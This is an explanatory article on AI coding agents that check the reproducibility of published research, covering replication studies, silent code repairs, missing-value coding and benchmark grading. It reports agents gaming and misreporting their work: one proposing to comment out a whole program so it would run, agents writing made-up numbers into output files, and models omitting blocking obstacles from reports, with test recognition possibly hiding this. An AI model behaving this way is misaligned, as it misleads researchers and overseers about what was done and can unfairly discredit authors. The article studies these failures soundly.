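Their test does include ten tasks that are impossible because the necessary data is missing. Both agents correctly answered "No Data" to all ten in the main experiment (the article elsewhere gives Codex's score as 90%), though they did worse when given the paper or a slanted prompt. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a checker that wrongly accepted one such case in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. None of the ten involves a package that runs properly but produces a number that contradicts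 the paper.

### Checking 384 political science studies

Xu and Yang sampled 384 of the 3,464 quantitative articles in three leading political science journals, taking eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025, and did not limit the sample to papers known to reproduce. Their system gives the language model less freedom than Claude Code or Codex has by default. A Claude model directs the work and interprets errors, but fixed programs download the package, repair file paths and run the code. A model that can read images then extracts the coefficients from the published tables, and another program compares them with the output. When a new kind of failure occurs, the Claude model suggests a fix, which the researchers review before adding it to the programs for later runs.

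A paper counted as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched after rounding. Figures, descriptive tables and standard errors did not count. Most papers that missed this standard were never compared, because 109 had no replication package and another 24 depended on restricted data. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 papers (94.4%), or 62% of the whole sample.

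Much of the loss comes from the older papers. After weighting the sample to represent all the articles, Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% were fully reproducible before the journals adopted stricter data-sharing rules in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterwards. The difference mainly reflects whether authors posted their files, so it doesn't measure how careful they were.

Xu and Yang explain what went wrong with each of the 14 papers that had usable material but fell short:

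- Seven packages lacked some data or code, or contained a corrupt data file.
- Four needed steps that the system couldn't carry out, such as reconstructing results that the code had transformed after estimating them.
- One package's output seemed to belong to an appendix, and the system couldn't link it to the main table.
- One script kept crashing after it had produced valid estimates.
- In one paper, the code ran and gave numbers that differed from the published ones.

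Only the last of these is clearly a mismatch between a paper and its own code. A reader told only that these 14 papers were not fully reproducible might suspect the published numbers in all of them, including the four where the system was at fault.

The system also repaired ten packages that would otherwise have failed, and nine of them then reproduced fully. Most of the repairs were routine, such as installing user-written Stata commands or replacing outdated syntax. In one package the script used a column name that did not exist in the data, and the system corrected it. Half of the papers that went through the full process took less than ten minutes, and the slowest took about an hour. The system does not currently handle very long computations, such as large simulations.

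As in the economics and political science project, journals had already checked many of these packages before publication, so the 94.4% reflects the papers as much as the system. The 67 studies that people had reproduced by hand are a better test of the system, because the right answers were known. It recovered the main estimates in all 67 once the researchers supplied their own copies of the 12 missing packages. But the researchers had also used these studies to develop the system, and an early version succeeded on only about 63% of the collection that includes them. The largest improvement came from having the system read the paper first to find its files, because it had often downloaded the wrong dataset.

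## Repairs that change the analysis and go unreported

In one of the packages that Xu and Yang's system repaired, the script used a column name that wasn't in the data, and the system replaced it with one that was. This is harmless if the script refers to "maths_score" and the data only have "math_score". But if the data have "math_score_2019" and "math_score_2020", the choice of column decides which exam the script analyses, and the script will finish either way. A repair can get the code running and also change the answer. If the agent doesn't mention the change in its report, it has made a silent fix, and a reader will assume that the number came from the authors' own analysis.

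### Which repairs can change the result

A repair changes the analysis if it affects which data enter the calculation or what the code computes from them. A repair that does neither should leave the result unchanged.

Suppose the script for the school breakfast study has a broken path to its data. If an agent corrects the path so that the script opens the same 412-row file, the calculation doesn't change. But if the agent can't find that file, it might point the script to an earlier 431-row version that still includes the pupils the researchers later removed because they changed school. That changes the sample, even though both repairs edit the same line of code.

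| Repair | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Correcting the path to the same file | Nothing |
| Installing a missing package in the authors' version | Nothing |
| Installing a newer version of a package | The calculation, if a default setting has changed |
| Translating Stata code into Python or R | The data or the calculation, because the languages treat missing values differently and use different default formulas |
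| Substituting another file | The data |
| Dropping rows or filling in missing values | The data |
| Shortening a simulation | The precision of the result |
| Adding an error handler that skips a failed step | The data or the calculation, depending on the step |

The test identifies repairs that could change a result, but many of them won't. A newer package usually gives the same number as the old one. Some repairs that do change the calculation are correct, because the deposited code had a fault. The reader needs to know about a repair even when it leaves the result unchanged or fixes a real fault.

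### A worked example

A data file has ten rows. Six contain the scores 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, which have a mean of 5, and the other four contain "N/A". The script tries to add up the column and stops, because it can't add text to numbers.

An agent could drop the four rows containing "N/A", which gives a mean of 30 ÷ 6 = 5. It could also replace each "N/A" with zero, which gives 30 ÷ 10 = 3. Both versions run without error and produce normal-looking output.

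Dropping the rows is usually the better choice for exam scores, because "N/A" probably means that nobody recorded a score, while a zero means that the pupil got everything wrong. But if the column counted visits to a doctor, a clerk might have written "N/A" for people who made none, and zero would be right. The error message doesn't show what the entries mean, so the agent has to find out from the README, the codebook or the paper.

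Changing a few rows can remove a finding. Suppose 206 pupils had breakfast at school and scored 63.2 on average, while 206 did not and scored 60.0. If ten of the breakfast pupils had no score, the 63.2 is the average of the other 196. Replacing the ten missing scores with zeros lowers that average to about 60.1 and shrinks the difference between the groups from 3.2 points to 0.1.

### Changes that come from the software

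The agent may also change how the code treats missing values without deciding to, by running an old script in a newer version of R. Before version 4.0, released in 2020, R by default stored a column of text as numbered categories. Converting that column to numbers then returned the category numbers instead of the scores. In the ten-row file, the entries 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and "N/A" would become categories 1 to 6, and the mean would be 4.2. Newer versions keep the text as text, so the same conversion turns "N/A" into a missing value, and a script that skips missing values gives a mean of 5.

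If the paper reported a value of 4.2, an agent using a current version of R would find a discrepancy, and the paper would indeed be wrong. But a reader who didn't know the agent had changed the version would struggle to work out why the original code no longer produced 4.2.

Translating a script into another language, even line by line, can also change the result because languages handle missing values differently. Suppose the four entries are now properly marked as missing, and the script calculates the share of pupils who scored above 4. Four of the six known scores qualify. Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so a simple comparison counts eight pupils out of ten, or 80%. In Python, pandas counts a missing value as not above 4, which gives 40%, half the Stata figure. In R, the comparison returns a missing value, and if the script then skips those rows, the answer is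 67%.

Default formulas differ too. The standard deviation of the six scores is 2.00 in Stata and R, which divide by one less than the number of observations. The Python library NumPy divides by the full number by default and gives 1.83. Regression packages can also differ in whether they drop singletons, which Straus proposed as the explanation for the sample sizes in the voting-by-mail study. People who translate code by hand also make these mistakes, but they are more likely to remember that they translated it.

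### Shortened simulations and hidden errors

An agent may also change code that works but takes too long. Some papers use a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data show an effect at least as large as the real one. Suppose the true share is 4%, just under the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. If the agent cuts the number of shuffles to 100 to save time, the standard error rises to about 2 points, and the test could easily return 6%, making a significant result look insignificant.

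Error handlers are harder to spot. An error handler is code that catches an error and lets the script continue, and programmers often have good reasons to use one. But suppose the breakfast script reads one file for each of the ten schools, and one won't open. If the agent adds a handler that skips that file, the script will produce an estimate from nine schools.

A handler can also create a false match. Many replication packages include saved results from the authors' own run. If the estimation step fails and a handler hides the failure, a later script may load those results and print 3.2. The agent then reports a match, although it has only compared the authors' saved output with their paper.

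### How a silent fix misleads

A silent fix can hide that the deposited code does not work, even when the published number is correct. If the authors dropped the four "N/A" rows by hand and published a mean of 5, the deposited script will stop when anyone runs it. An agent that drops the rows will also get 5. If it then reports only that the result reproduces, readers will think the package is complete, and the next person to run it will get an error.

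An unreported repair can also hide a mistake in the paper. If the published 3 came from wrongly replacing the missing scores with zeros, an agent that did the same would correctly report a match. A reader who knew about the zeros would probably still object to the number.

A silent fix can also create a mismatch that the reader blames on the authors. Suppose the paper gives a mean of 5, but the agent fills in missing values with zeros and gets 3. The agent might then report that the code gives 3 and that the paper overstates the mean by two-thirds, even though the agent introduced the error. This is most likely to harm authors whose result was right but whose package had a small technical fault.

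A vague disclosure can be nearly as misleading as none. "Cleaned the score column so that the script runs" describes both repairs, while "replaced four N/A values with zero" lets a reader judge the choice. A log of every change would help, but it must cover more than the differences between the original and repaired scripts, because an agent can install a newer package or overwrite a data file without editing the code.

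### How often repairs restore the original result

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, measured how well models repair broken code. They took five social science studies whose R code reproduced the published results and inserted errors to make 130 broken versions. Because they had the correct output, they could count a repair as a failure if the script ran but gave a different answer.

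The easiest category contained wrong paths, missing packages and simple typos. The middle category added outdated packages, several syntax errors at once, and missing variables or small pieces of code. In the hardest, whole parts of the analysis were missing. In one example, the researchers replaced the body of a function with a line that stops the script with the message "Not implemented". To repair it, a model has to work out what the function did and write a new one, so it supplies part of the calculation itself. Most repairs in the easiest category leave the calculation unchanged.

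The researchers compared two setups. In the simpler one, a model received the script and the error log and returned a corrected script, which a separate program ran. The model had up to five attempts and could not open files or run anything itself. In the other, an agent worked inside the folder for up to 20 minutes. The table shows the share of broken versions for which Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model from Alibaba, restored the original output. The first row gives its results when it also received the paper, the other scripts and detailed instructions. OpenCode is another harness, and Claude Code ran Qwen3-Coder here instead of one of Anthropic's models.

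| | Paths, packages, typos | Outdated packages, small gaps | Missing parts of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected script only | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Agent in OpenCode | 81.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Agent in Claude Code | 96.3% | 91.7% | 82.1% |

The agents did much better than the same model without tools, but their success fell as the repairs required more of the analysis. Information about the study also helped, probably because an error message may show where a script stopped but rarely shows what the missing code was supposed to calculate. Without tools, GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of the hardest cases when it had only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when it also had the paper, the other scripts and fuller instructions.

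In the hardest category, the agent in Claude Code failed on about 18% of cases. Some of the scripts may have crashed or run out of time, and others may have finished with the wrong output. Shah and colleagues do not separate the two, although they plan to study repairs that run but give incorrect results. The difference matters because a user has no stored copy of the correct output to compare with a repaired script's output.

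The rates are reported with decimals but aren't that precise. All 130 cases come from five studies, and the percentages can't all have been calculated from the same sets of cases, so some runs may be missing from the totals. The correct results were in a folder the agents could have opened. The researchers told the agents not to open it until the repaired script had run, and found no early access when they read the logs.

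The researchers also told the agents to make the smallest fix that would work, to write missing code instead of commenting out the lines that called for it, to log every edit and to finish with a summary of the changes. An agent that is only asked to "get this running" might do worse. The study measured how often repairs were right, but it did not test whether the summaries disclosed all of them.

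### Programs that run and compute nothing

Commenting out a line of code makes the computer ignore it. This is a quick way to get past an error, but an agent can take it too far. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to help reviewers check the code that accompanies computer security papers. In one run during development, the tool's agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run successfully. The program would then calculate and print nothing, and the tool's assessment of it was wrong.

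The researchers noticed this and changed the agent's instructions. They do not explain how they noticed or say which model was involved. Their main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, after a smaller Llama model from Meta had done badly in early trials. Current models are much stronger and may be less likely to do anything so crude. But the case shows that running without errors is a poor measure of success, because an empty program also runs without errors.

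Heye and colleagues also ran the agent on the code for 311 papers that human reviewers had tested in an earlier study. The agent judged that it had got 69 of them running, but the human reviewers had managed to run only 23 of those 69. The agent may have properly repaired the code for the other 46, since the human results count only code that ran by following the authors' instructions, and the agent was free to make repairs. But it may have got some of them to finish by removing or bypassing the part that failed. Heye and colleagues don't say how many belong to each group, and the only way to find out is to inspect the changes and the output.

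In another run, the agent reported that it could not use nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard. This was a failure of problem-solving, because the agent could have made the edit with an ordinary command. But an agent that gives up openly can be more useful than one that appears to succeed, because a reviewer who read this message would have known where the work had stopped and could have fixed the problem in a minute.

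### Whether agents mention what blocked them

An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may leave readers thinking that it did the whole check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

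Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses the system card's summary, which says that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend). Mowshowitz is not reassured, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. The summary also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will omit more of them from its reports in ordinary use than the tests suggest.

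This is the most direct evidence here on whether current models disclose problems, but it comes from workplace-style tasks in general, and the rate on replication packages could be higher or lower than in OpenAI's tests. "More often" also describes a change from the previous model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model will report more completely just because it is better at the work. A more capable agent may have more ways around a missing file. For example, it could rebuild the dataset from other files in the package, where an older agent would have stopped with an error.

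OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Other harnesses may lack those instructions, so two people who check the same paper with the same model could get reports that disclose different things. Even with the instructions, some omissions remained, so a report that mentions no obstacles could still come from a run that had several.

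## Misread data and assumptions that were never tested

When part of the code is missing, the agent has to write it, and the files may not contain everything it needs. It can fill a gap with a wrong guess and the script will still run, so the agent doesn't get the error message that a crash would give it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls plausible but incorrect outputs with no sign of failure "silent errors", and reports that they persisted even in an agent that repeatedly checked its own work.

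### What the agent has to work out

Suppose the authors of the school breakfast study deposit the exam results and the breakfast registers but forget the cleaning script. To get to 3.2, the agent has to answer several questions that the script would have settled:

- What does each column mean? "Score" could be a raw mark or a mark adjusted for the pupil's age.
- Which value stands for a missing answer? It could be a blank, a zero or −9.
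- What does one row stand for? It could be a pupil, or a pupil in one term.
- Which cases did the researchers leave out? The file might include pupils who sat a different version of the exam.
- How do the files join? Matching pupils by name instead of by ID number could mix up two children called Emma Jones.

A mistake about what each row represents can change the conclusion without changing the estimate. If the register has one row per pupil for each of three terms, joining it to the exam results turns 412 pupils into 1,236 rows, with every score appearing three times. The difference between the groups is still 3.2 points. But an ordinary regression treats the copies as extra pupils, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of about √3. A standard error that should be 2 points becomes about 1.15, and a result that was not statistically significant now appears to be. Counting the rows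 after the join would reveal the problem, but comparing the estimate with the paper's would not.

Agents don't always make such checks unprompted. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked agents to convert eight published sets of mouse brain recordings into a common format. In early tests, the agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and did not check whether the number of trials matched the number in the paper. Zhang and Branson then wrote detailed instructions that required these checks. Even so, only 11 of 48 runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 agreed with a human-made reference on every measure.

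Those measures could reject a harmless choice, such as recording time in seconds instead of minutes, and they could miss a serious error. One run grouped the recordings into such long intervals that much of the change in brain activity disappeared, yet its data scored better than the reference. Newer models and different instructions sometimes helped, but no combination that Zhang and Branson tried eliminated the failures.

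### Forty missing answers

When someone skips a survey question that asks for a rating from 1 to 7, the dataset often stores a number outside that scale, and the codebook explains what it means. An agent that doesn't read the codebook may treat that number as an answer and include it in the average.

If missing answers are coded as 99, the mean becomes (960 × 4.0 + 40 × 99) ÷ 1,000 = 7.8, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 7. A code of 9 gives a mean of 4.2, which looks normal. The last row of the table covers the case where an earlier step has replaced the missing answers with 1, a valid answer.

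| How the 40 missing answers enter the calculation | Mean | Highest value | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4.0 | 7 | 960 |
| As 99 | 7.8 | 99 | 1,000 |
| As 9 | 4.2 | 9 | 1,000 |
| As 1 | 3.9 | 7 | 1,000 |

Checking that the mean lies between 1 and 7 catches only the 99. Checking the highest value, or listing how many people gave each answer, also catches the 9. None of these checks catches the 1, so the agent has to compare the number of answers with the 960 in the paper or codebook, or go back to the raw data.

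As with the missing breakfast scores, a shift from 4.0 to 4.2 matters more when groups are compared. If all 40 missing answers come from one of two groups of 500 that both average 4.0, reading 9 as an answer raises that group's average to 4.4 and creates a false difference between the groups.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well models that run on users' own machines could prepare data from a long-running survey. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked fine. The researchers found the errors only by comparing every cell with a correct version of the dataset, which someone checking a published paper won't usually have. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the correct coefficients in every regression they tried.

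### When the paper doesn't mention the code for a missing answer

Reading a paper closely doesn't always reveal how its data are coded. The immigration study that 85 human teams tried to reproduce uses a survey in which 999,996 in the 1996 household income column means "no answer". Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions this. A simple upper limit on income might not catch the code either, because 999,996 is an ordinary income in some currencies.

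In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to reproduce 72 coefficients from that study. They found three other choices that the original paper left out: how to classify people outside the labour force, how to group the education codes, and which country to use as the baseline. The original study's Stata script specifies all four. Without it, the agents made different choices in different runs, and the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000 for each outcome.

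With the original code, Claude Code and Codex both matched all the coefficients. With only the methods description, they matched about 1% or fewer to the last decimal place, but Claude Code agreed with the paper on direction and statistical significance for 69% of coefficients, and Codex for 78%. That agreement rose above 91% when they also had the exact specification of the regressions. An agent that makes only defensible choices will usually get slightly different numbers, so a small numerical difference in a reanalysis is very weak evidence of a mistake in the paper.

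### Rebuilding 48 papers from their methods

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested reanalysis on a larger scale, with 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication had already found that each paper's own code gave the published results.

A language model read each paper and described its data, variables and regressions without giving any results. It also made an empty copy of each table. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the data, but not the paper or its original code, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. Hiding the published numbers stopped the agent from copying them. A program then compared the new tables with the originals cell by cell. There were 222 original tables with 14,214 cells, of which 5,149 were regression coefficients.

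The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, between 78% and 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did best, with over 80% of its coefficients inside the original 95% confidence interval. The strongest agents reproduced more than 40% of the coefficients almost exactly.

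These figures leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the total. The confidence interval is also a lenient standard. If the breakfast study's estimate of 3.2 had a standard error of 1.5, its interval would run from about 0.3 to 6.1, and an agent that got 5.9 would count as agreeing.

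Some of the new numbers were very far off. Kohler and colleagues looked at these informally and concluded that most came from differences in units, such as a paper that reports dollars when its data are in cents. Others came from choosing the wrong dataset among several similar ones. A person could quickly spot a factor of 100, but an automatic comparison might report it as a huge discrepancy.

The results also varied between runs. Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.4 each worked through 20 of the papers three times. The overall grade for most tables hardly changed between runs, but about half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount.

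### Tracing each difference to its cause

For tables that matched poorly, GPT-5.4 compared the original code with the agent's code to find the step where they diverged. A model then checked the paper and the extracted description to find the cause. The data could be missing, the paper could omit or contradict what the original code did, the description could have left something out, or the agent could have failed to follow the description.

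This process found a specific cause for more than three-quarters of the differences. The most common cause was that a paper did not fully or correctly describe its own code. Agent errors were the second most common, and they made up a smaller share for the strongest agents.

Claude Code misread data about political parties in two of the examples. In one dataset, it assumed that party 100 was the Democrats, perhaps because 100 is their standard code in data on the US Congress, but the correct code was 200. In another, it took the answers A1 and A2 to mean support for the Democrats, when the correct ones were A4 and A5. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode interpreted both correctly.

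Kohler and colleagues attribute both errors to the papers, because neither explains how its data record party. That is fair, but Claude Code also did not successfully test its guess. If the first dataset included politicians' names, looking up one well-known Democrat would have settled the question. An incomplete paper and an untested assumption can both contribute to an error, and a scheme that assigns one cause to each difference will hide one of them.

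Some of the assignments of blame also look inconsistent. One paper used a specialised method to estimate how much of an effect works through another variable, and several agents replaced it with something simpler. The tracing process attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent, for contradicting the description it had received, but attributed similar substitutions by other agents to the paper, for leaving the method out. All the agents had the same description, so it's hard to see how both could be right. The general finding that papers leave out a lot is plausible, especially given the four unstated choices in the immigration study, but the exact division of blame is less certain.

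### Testing a claim instead of rebuilding a table

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) set a looser task in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a dataset, a short claim and the paper, but no code, and it had to choose one reasonable analysis to test the claim. It did this five times for each study. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the most common conclusion.

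They measured effects with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. If the breakfast study's scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, its 3.2-point difference would be a d of 0.2. They counted an effect as recovered if the model's d was within 0.05 of the original, which here would mean a difference between 2.4 and 4.0 points.

The first version of the study covered 76 claims, and a later version covered 180. Other researchers had already asked people to reanalyse some of the same studies, which allows a comparison.

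| | Studies compared | Effect size recovered | Same conclusion as the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Opus 4.7 | 69 | 41% | 96% |
| Later version, Opus 4.7 | 169 | 24% | 80% |
| Later version, Opus 4.7 on studies that people also reanalysed | 82 | 40% | 95% |
| Later version, people on those studies | 82 | 28% | 83% |

The first version gave human rates of 34% for effect sizes and 74% for conclusions, although people reached the paper's conclusion in 81% of the 69 studies it compared directly.

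The figures for the original 82 studies and the expanded set of 169 imply that, on the 87 added studies, the model recovered only about 9% of effect sizes and agreed with about two-thirds of conclusions. The reason isn't clear, but the earlier human project may have favoured studies whose data were easier for outsiders to use. The comparison with people covers only the original 82 studies, on which the model did well.

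Even there, the comparison doesn't show that the model is better at this work. The human analysts could choose any defensible method, so some may have departed from the original on purpose. Holtdirk and colleagues don't claim that either side is better. Agreement on conclusions is also easy to reach, because each claim came from a paper that supported it.

The results differed little whether the model received the whole paper, the paper without its methods section, or only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that once the model finds one plausible way to connect the claim to the data, further detail about the methods has little influence. In the immigration study, by contrast, more detail helped a lot. The agents there had to reproduce particular tables, while Opus 4.7 only had to choose a reasonable analysis. A user who wants to check a specific number should therefore name it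 and ask the agent to follow the paper's method, because an agent that has the methods section may not use it.

In nine of 6,300 runs across all the models and conditions, the agent reported one kind of test statistic as another, which produced a Cohen's d of about 40,000. The researchers reviewed every value above 10 and removed these runs. As with the survey mean of 7.8, the error was easy to find because the result was absurd, but a similar error that produced a plausible value, such as 0.4, would probably have stayed in the data.

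### The same error in run after run

Repeating an analysis helps only if the mistakes differ between runs. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from a study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The agent received the data and an explanation of the columns, but not the study's paper or code.

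The researchers did 27 runs, divided equally among three versions of Claude: Chat, Code and the more autonomous Cowork. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received brief definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a detailed plan that the researchers had drawn up from the original paper's methods.

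One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The original analysis included 5,978 eyes. Of the nine runs that wrote their own plan, seven included only 5,794, including all six runs in Chat and Code. In those six, the researchers traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality, which used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" and so excluded eyes exactly on the cutoff.

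The main results barely changed. The median time was 2.03 to 2.04 years in every completed run. The original study found that for every five more letters an eye could read at the start, its chance of reaching the target at any given time was 1.434 times as high. The runs in Code gave 1.075 per letter, which is about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵). Someone who compared only these results would have found nothing wrong, and would have been reassured that six runs had the same sample size.

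The detailed plan mostly corrected the sample, and seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes. The plan also contained an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the regression, with the reason. The agent included it anyway, and in four of the eight runs the estimate of 1.434 fell to between 1.22 and 1.26. Code can depart from even a good plan, so a reviewer has to read the regression formula itself.

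One run divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which made the model look much better at predicting outcomes than it was. The same run reversed another result. The assistant wrote in its summary that eyes with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. That surprising result should have prompted it to check the code.

The agent also never tested the regressions' assumption that each factor's relative effect stays constant over time, although it mentioned the assumption in one run. Several factors in these data violate it. The original analysis had the same weakness, so matching its numbers would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. This shows that an agent may be able to run a check but not do so until someone asks. The study covers one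 model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Numerical physics without the code

Physics simulations leave even more to infer, because papers often omit details such as starting values, step sizes and stopping rules. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks from published papers in 11 areas of physics. The agents had the paper and instructions but no code, so they had to write the simulation from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had first reproduced each result to confirm that it was possible and to provide a reference.

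The overall score gave 60% of the weight to the accuracy of the numbers, 30% to the code, and 5% each to understanding the method and completing the task. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest average, 34% over three runs per task. It scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for accurate numbers. The other models were Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5. No agent scored above 90% on all four parts of any task. Much stronger models have come out since, so current agents would probably do better.

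One agent misread a symbol in an older paper on the strong nuclear force. The paper used the letter k for the tension that holds quarks together. The agent had switched to a more modern form of the equations, which uses the Greek letter κ for something else, and treated k as κ. Qiu and colleagues found that agents also tended to fill gaps in a method with the most common choice instead of working out what suited the paper.

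A result can look right even when the method is wrong. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the full equations with a much simpler version. Its total binding energies and nuclear sizes were still reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million. A user who checked only the binding energies would have accepted the simulation.

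When a simulation gave a strange result, the agents rarely worked backwards to find the cause. In one task, a missing step moved a laser pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, so the output was almost entirely zeros. In several others, the agent gave up on a failing simulation and, against instructions, filled the output files with made-up numbers from a simple formula. The files had the right format, and the substitution was hard to detect without reading the code.

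## Matching the output to the published claim

Even when the calculation is right, the agent has to find the relevant number in the output and decide whether it agrees with the paper. The easiest level of CORE-Bench, which supplies the output, tests only this step. In 2024, the best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested failed on 40% of papers at that level. Newer models do far better, but calculating or reporting the wrong quantity was still the most common failure in the 2026 tests by Nadgir and colleagues.

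### Finding the right number

Suppose the school breakfast study reports its estimate of 3.2 in the second column of its main table. The script prints six regressions, labelled "model 1" to "model 6", and nothing in the output links them to the columns. The agent has to work out from the paper that the second column adjusts for last year's score and leaves out pupils who moved. Then it has to find the regression that does both and read the row for breakfast, not the row for last year's score.

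Searching the output for "3.2" is quicker but risky. If a script prints 40 numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 10 and rounded to one decimal place, the chance that at least one is 3.2 by coincidence is about one in three. An agent that stops at the first hit could report a match for a number unrelated to breakfast.

Agents sometimes look in the wrong place. In a CORE-Bench task about heart measurements, GPT-5.4 running in CORE-Agent missed a script that was one folder deeper than it had searched. It instead took its answer from text in the saved output of an unrelated analysis that used different data. The agent that checked the voting-from-jail study seems to have made a similar mistake when it took its figures on Black voters from an appendix table.

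Sometimes several outputs fit the request. One CORE-Bench question called for a p-value, but three in the results qualified. Another called for the colour of a line that appeared in two charts in different colours. Nadgir and colleagues changed the grading to accept every valid answer. An agent asked to "check the main result" of a paper faces the same ambiguity, and its report may not mention the other results that fit.

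Harnesses often pass only part of a long output to the model. If the breakfast script prints 5,000 lines and the model receives the first and last few hundred, the main table may be in the missing part. The agent can save the output to a file and search it, but if it doesn't notice the gap, it may use the last table it received instead or conclude that the script never produced the result.

### New output and old files

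A number in the results folder may come from the authors' saved results rather than the agent's run. In one of the 20 CORE-Bench tasks with shortcuts, an agent could get the answer by counting the spreadsheet rows that met a condition, without reproducing the paper's results. A file's date doesn't reliably show where it came from, because copying or unpacking can change it. Moving the saved results elsewhere before the run is safer, because any results file that then appears must be new.

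New output can also mislead if the agent runs only part of the code. One CORE-Bench script sets its random seed at the start and later draws random samples to calculate a p-value. An agent that runs only the later part skips the seed and may get a different p-value each time, although nothing is wrong with the paper or its code.

### Reading charts

In 2024, at the easiest level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of written questions but only 59% of questions that required it to read a chart or other image. Agents also often picked the wrong chart when the code produced several.

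An agent can often avoid reading the chart, because the code that draws it has the numbers. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code took 3% of its answers from an image, while CORE-Agent took 31%. For one task about a chart of political news sharing, the model in CORE-Agent used a separate image-reading model and got the wrong group. It caught the mistake because its own calculation in Python gave a different answer, which it then confirmed in R. In Claude Code, the same model calculated the group averages directly and never drew the chart.

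Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that read a chart after the original code had run cleanly were right 93% of the time, compared with 47% for agents that fell back on a chart after abandoning the original code. Misread charts probably explain only part of that gap, since the second group was already having trouble and may have had the wrong chart.

### How close is close enough

A published 3.2 could be any value from 3.15 to 3.25, so the natural first step is to round the new number to the same number of decimal places. This works for most results, although 3.249 counts as a match and 3.251 as a mismatch.

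Results that vary from run to run need a wider tolerance. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted an agent's answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval. This is a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time, if the results follow a normal distribution:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

n is the number of runs, and s is the standard deviation of their results. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer runs, because s is then a less reliable estimate of the true variation. The 1 under the square root accounts for variation in the next run, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the mean. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends about 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

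One of the social science packages described earlier gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 in three runs. Their mean is 2.347 and their standard deviation is 0.031, so the rule would accept anything from about 2.19 to 2.50. That range is five times as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest runs, and a mistake that moved the result from 2.35 to 2.45 would pass. More runs narrow the interval because the multiplier falls, from 4.97 with three runs to 2.37 with ten.

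Conversely, the rule can be too strict when the results don't vary. Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that change between runs. For the others, the three manual runs should be identical, which makes s zero and shrinks the interval to a single value. But computers store most decimals approximately, and a different processor or software version can change the last digit. If the manual runs gave 0.8571428571428571 and an agent got 0.8571428571428572, the rule would mark the agent wrong.

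*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's prediction intervals, which were meant to allow for rounding and noise, penalised tiny differences when results were fully deterministic. Rounding in the answer key caused similar errors. In one task, a text file gave an accuracy score in full and a chart gave it rounded. The agent reported the full figure and failed because the key had the rounded one.

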